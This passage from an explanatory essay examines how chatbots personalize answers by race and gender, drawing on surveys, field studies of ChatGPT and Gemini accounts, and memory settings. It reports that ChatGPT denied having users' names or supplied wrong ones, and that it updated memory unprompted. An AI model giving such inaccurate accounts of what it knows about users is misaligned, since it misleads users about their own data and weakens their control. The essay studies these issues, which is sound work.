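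The size of a dataset determines how small a difference an auditor can detect. Suppose about half of all answers use simple language, and an auditor is checking whether answers to women do so more often than answers to men. With 100,000 independent answers for each group, a gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant. With 80 for each group, the gap has to be about 15 points. A company with millions of chats will find statistically significant differences that no user would care about, so it should decide in advance how large a gap matters. An outside team with a few dozen volunteers shouldn't treat a null result as reassurance, because it can miss a serious gap.

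The Princeton researchers detected a small shift with only 160 people because they asked many questions and compared each account with itself. An audit of salary or medical advice could use the same design. The assistant would answer the same questions on each participant's account with memory on and off, and the researchers would check whether memory changed the answers differently for women and men. Comparing two groups of people would reintroduce some of the noise that comparing each account with itself removes, so the audit would probably need many more than 160 participants.

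## What users from different groups say they want

An audit can find that women and men get different answers, but it can't show whether they mind. A woman looking for women's haircuts gets a worse answer from an assistant that ignores her gender. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked Americans in April and May 2025 what they wanted personalized, then checked what people's own chatbots did in a second study during the same months.

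### Sixty questions

The survey had 1,200 participants: 300 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant saw 20 of 60 questions someone might ask a chatbot and selected the ones for which they wanted a personalized answer. They then chose which of their traits, such as race, gender, age or occupation, the chatbot should use.

Whether people wanted personalization depended on the question. About 66% wanted it for "What should I make for dinner tonight?", compared with 21% for a request to write Python code. Few wanted the assistant to take their race or gender into account, though Black participants and women wanted this more often than White participants and men. The table gives the share of questions where people wanted this and how worried they were, on a scale from 0 to 10. The first and last rows are about race in the columns for Black and White participants,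 and about gender in the columns for women and men.

| Measure | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the trait to count | 16.7% | 11.1% | 23.0% | 19.9% |
| Worry about generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Worry about stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Black participants did not want race to count in five out of six cases. A developer who took the first row to mean that Black users want answers based on race, and applied that to all of them, would usually go against what they said.

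The survey's wording probably raised some of the scores in the second row. Before the question about generic answers, participants were told that internet users tend to be wealthier, more educated and "Asian or White", and that default answers may be aimed at them. That sentence mentions race but not gender, and the gap in worry is much larger by race than by gender. The gaps in the third row are bigger and don't have this problem.

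The chatbot's picture also affected how much personalization people wanted. Some participants saw the chatbot as a White woman called Kate, some as a Black woman called Imani, and some saw no face. They wanted personalization from Kate on 43.5% of questions and from Imani on 40.6%. Both Black and White participants wanted the chatbot to consider race more often when its race differed from their own. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may infer from the face whom the company built the product for, so a Black user who sees Kate asks for more adjustment.

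### What people's own chatbots recommended

The second study had 800 participants, split equally among the same four groups and between ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. They turned personalization on, pasted 13 standard questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. Seven questions matched topics from the survey, four were about science or ethics, and two were about which credit cards to apply for and where in California to buy a house.

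Most comparisons between Black and White users, or between women and men, showed no significant difference. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods to them. Women tended to get cards with lower annual fees and neighbourhoods with lower incomes. The differences in fees and incomes were very small, and a card with a lower fee may be the better deal. But American law forbids advertisers to target housing and credit by gender, and it's unclear how those rules apply to a chatbot's recommendations.

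The recommendations were often generic. ChatGPT suggested five cuisines to cook to each of 387 users, and the five included both Italian and Mexican for 378 of them and Ethiopian for four. It suggested a dating app for queer people to only 14 of 77 queer users. When it did tailor its answer, the suggestion often didn't fit the user. It suggested Grindr, an app mainly for queer men, to 60 users, two of whom were queer men.

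Wang and colleagues also conclude that on most topics the chatbots personalized more than users wanted. This is the paper's weakest result. They measured personalization as the share of a user's recommendations outside the five most common ones, and compared it with the share of people who wanted personalization, which is a different quantity. A chatbot that ignored its users and picked films at random from a long list would score close to 100% on this measure. Unlike the Princeton audit, this study can't separate tailoring from chance, because each person asked each question only once.

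### Real accounts and invented ones

The researchers then repeated the test with invented users, adding a name or a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black", the wording Kantharuban and colleagues had used. With the explicit sentence, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to 100% of Black users and 6% of White users, and *Little Women* to all of the women and none of the men. Of the 400 real ChatGPT users, whose accounts used the same model, one got *Black Panther*.

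Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that tests with invented users can greatly exaggerate group differences. They are right if the aim is to estimate what ordinary users receive. But "keep in mind" is a request to use the information, and most real users had not made that request.

The data from real accounts can't rule out smaller gaps. With 200 people in each group, the share receiving a recommendation that about half of users get would have to differ by roughly ten percentage points to be significant in a simple comparison. About 40% of the ChatGPT users also had no saved memories, so the model had little information about them to use. ChatGPT's memory now draws on much more of a user's history, so the same study might find more personalization today.

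### The double bind

The philosopher Sukaina Hirji calls a choice an "oppressive double bind" when every option makes a person take part in their own oppression. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to personalization. If an assistant takes a Black woman's race and gender into account when it recommends films, its suggestions may follow stereotypes. If it doesn't, she gets films chosen for a default user, who is often a young, educated White man. The first harm is direct discrimination and the second is indirect, much like disparate treatment and disparate impact in American law.

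Kantharuban and colleagues found that White users got about the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, so they lose little by leaving it out and have an easier choice than other users. Suriyakumar and colleagues' conditions for truthful reporting wouldn't remove this inequality, because those conditions don't require the generic model to suit everyone.

The survey supports the double bind, between being stereotyped and getting generic answers, as a description of what people fear. It is weaker evidence that the same individuals have both worries, since a group's higher averages could come partly from different people. The field study mostly found the problem of generic answers, at least when comparing users by race. Black participants were slightly more worried about stereotypes than about generic answers, but the chatbots they used were mostly generic.

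The film recommendations had little middle ground. A Black user who said nothing about race almost never got *Black Panther*, and one who asked the model to keep race in mind always did. Users would probably get better recommendations by describing their tastes instead of their identity, for example by naming three favourite directors, but people whom the default already suits don't have to do this.

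More than half of every group in the survey said they would turn on each of the four kinds of personalization it offered, such as memory or search history. The rates were similar across groups, so the bind does not show up in people's settings either. Privacy was the most common reason against personalization in every group, and this shared concern may have outweighed the differences in worry about stereotypes.

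### Settings that most people didn't know about

ChatGPT's memory bank was a list of saved notes that users could read and edit. In the field study, 68% of the ChatGPT users did not know it existed, including 55% of those whose list had something in it. These figures imply that about 87% of people with an empty list were unaware of it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made 95% of 7,051 updates to the list without being asked, with no significant variation by demographic group.

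Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds, and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. They thought its memory differed from a person's because it was detailed, accurate, unemotional and permanent. They also thought it helped to build a relationship, as memory does between people, and they wanted to see and control it more easily. Twenty interviews are too few to establish whether such reactions are more common in one group, though they can explain them.

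In the field study, after seeing their memory settings, 91% of ChatGPT users said they would use memory, but only 26% chose to keep personalization on at the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the experience of seeing personalized answers. But the final question asked whether people wanted instructions for turning the feature off, and two of its three options assumed they would turn it off. The study had also told everyone to switch memory on and promised to help them switch it off afterwards, so some of the 74% were probably just restoring their earlier settings.

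Asking the chatbot what information it has about a user doesn't work well either. When users had entered their name in ChatGPT's settings, it denied having the name 39% of the time. When they had not entered a name, it produced one 24% of the time, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong.

Users also can't easily write a rule for the assistant to follow. Asked for one in the survey, 22% of people said not to personalize anything related to work, which was the most common theme, while 9% wanted personalization only for work. Yet 63% of those who saw a question about describing their strengths in a job interview wanted a personalized answer. Other rules, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required", leave the decision to the assistant.

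ChatGPT now has more controls, and according to OpenAI, users can correct a summary of what it remembers and sometimes see which sources shaped an answer. But the summary omits some details, and the list of sources may be incomplete. To fully remove a saved memory, users must delete the note, the chat it came from and any other copy. Using a temporary chat with personalization off is simpler, but users have to know to choose it before they start.

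### Larger surveys

Surveys outside this study reveal less about what different groups want. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) compares people by age and gender on their views of AI and their use of chatbots, search summaries and smart devices, but these comparisons don't show whether each group wants personalized answers.

The PRISM project asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the replies by theme. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of replies. Customization and fairness each appeared in 12%, and 1% of people explicitly rejected personalization.

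For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues went back to 530 of these people in 2025. They used a language model to sort the statements and found that 42.2% had wanted personalized guidance in 2023 and 49.8% did two years later. So one team found a wish for customization in 12% of the statements, while another found a wish for personalized guidance in 42% of a subset of them. The difference in people may explain a little of the gap, but the different definitions probably explain most of it. Even Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's two human readers interpreted "customization" differently. Any reported percentage of users who "want personalization" should therefore come with the question and the definition used.

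There is firmer evidence that people prefer being asked to having things inferred about them. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that rely on what users say or choose at 74.2, and of methods that infer things from their demographics, chats or psychology at 52.5. These ratings are averages over all participants, so they don't show whether the people most worried about stereotypes have a stronger preference.

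### Should each user just choose?

Because people within a group disagree so much, the obvious proposal is to let each user decide whether the assistant should consider their group. This respects both the Black users who want race considered and the larger number who don't, and developers don't have to guess. It is hard to find a better approach for recommending films, food and haircuts.

A switch for turning memory off helps only people who know it exists. Suppose that half of each of two groups want memory off, but 60% of the first group and 30% of the second know about the switch. Then 30% of the first group will turn memory off, compared with 15% of the second. A company that looked only at the settings would conclude that the second group minds memory less. A developer who leaves the choice to users still makes it for many of them, because those who never find the switch keep the default.

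A person's wishes may also reflect how others have treated them, as Emma's low salary expectations might. Past treatment can distort a preference, but it can also inform one. Someone who turns personalization off after years of clumsy stereotypes in adverts is reasonably predicting more of the same. A developer can't tell from a setting whether a preference is informed or distorted, and it would be insulting to assume that women's and Black users' wishes are the distorted ones. Everyone's choices are somewhat unstable. In the field study, offering 40 cents raised the share of people who handed over their saved memories from 21% to 44%. In *PRISM-X*, participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers.

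Users aren't entitled to decide what happens to other people. If a recruiter asks an assistant to favour candidates like those already hired, this harms a candidate like Emma, who never agreed to it. Many users accept this kind of limit. In the PRISM replies, 21% asked for AI to keep people safe, and some of them specifically wanted it not to help users harm others.

The best objection to overriding people's wishes for their own good is that it is paternalistic. A woman who asks for films aimed at women doesn't need protection from them. The objection is much less convincing when the user can't see what she has agreed to. If a woman ticks "take my gender into account" and then asks about salary, she probably doesn't want a lower figure. Giving her the full figure doesn't override her wishes, because she can still ask for less.

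Users can say whether they welcome different haircut suggestions for themselves, but one woman can't consent on another's behalf, and a user's preference doesn't show whether a salary figure is accurate. Answers about credit cards and neighbourhoods are even harder to judge, because the survey had no question about whether people wanted those answers to depend on gender.
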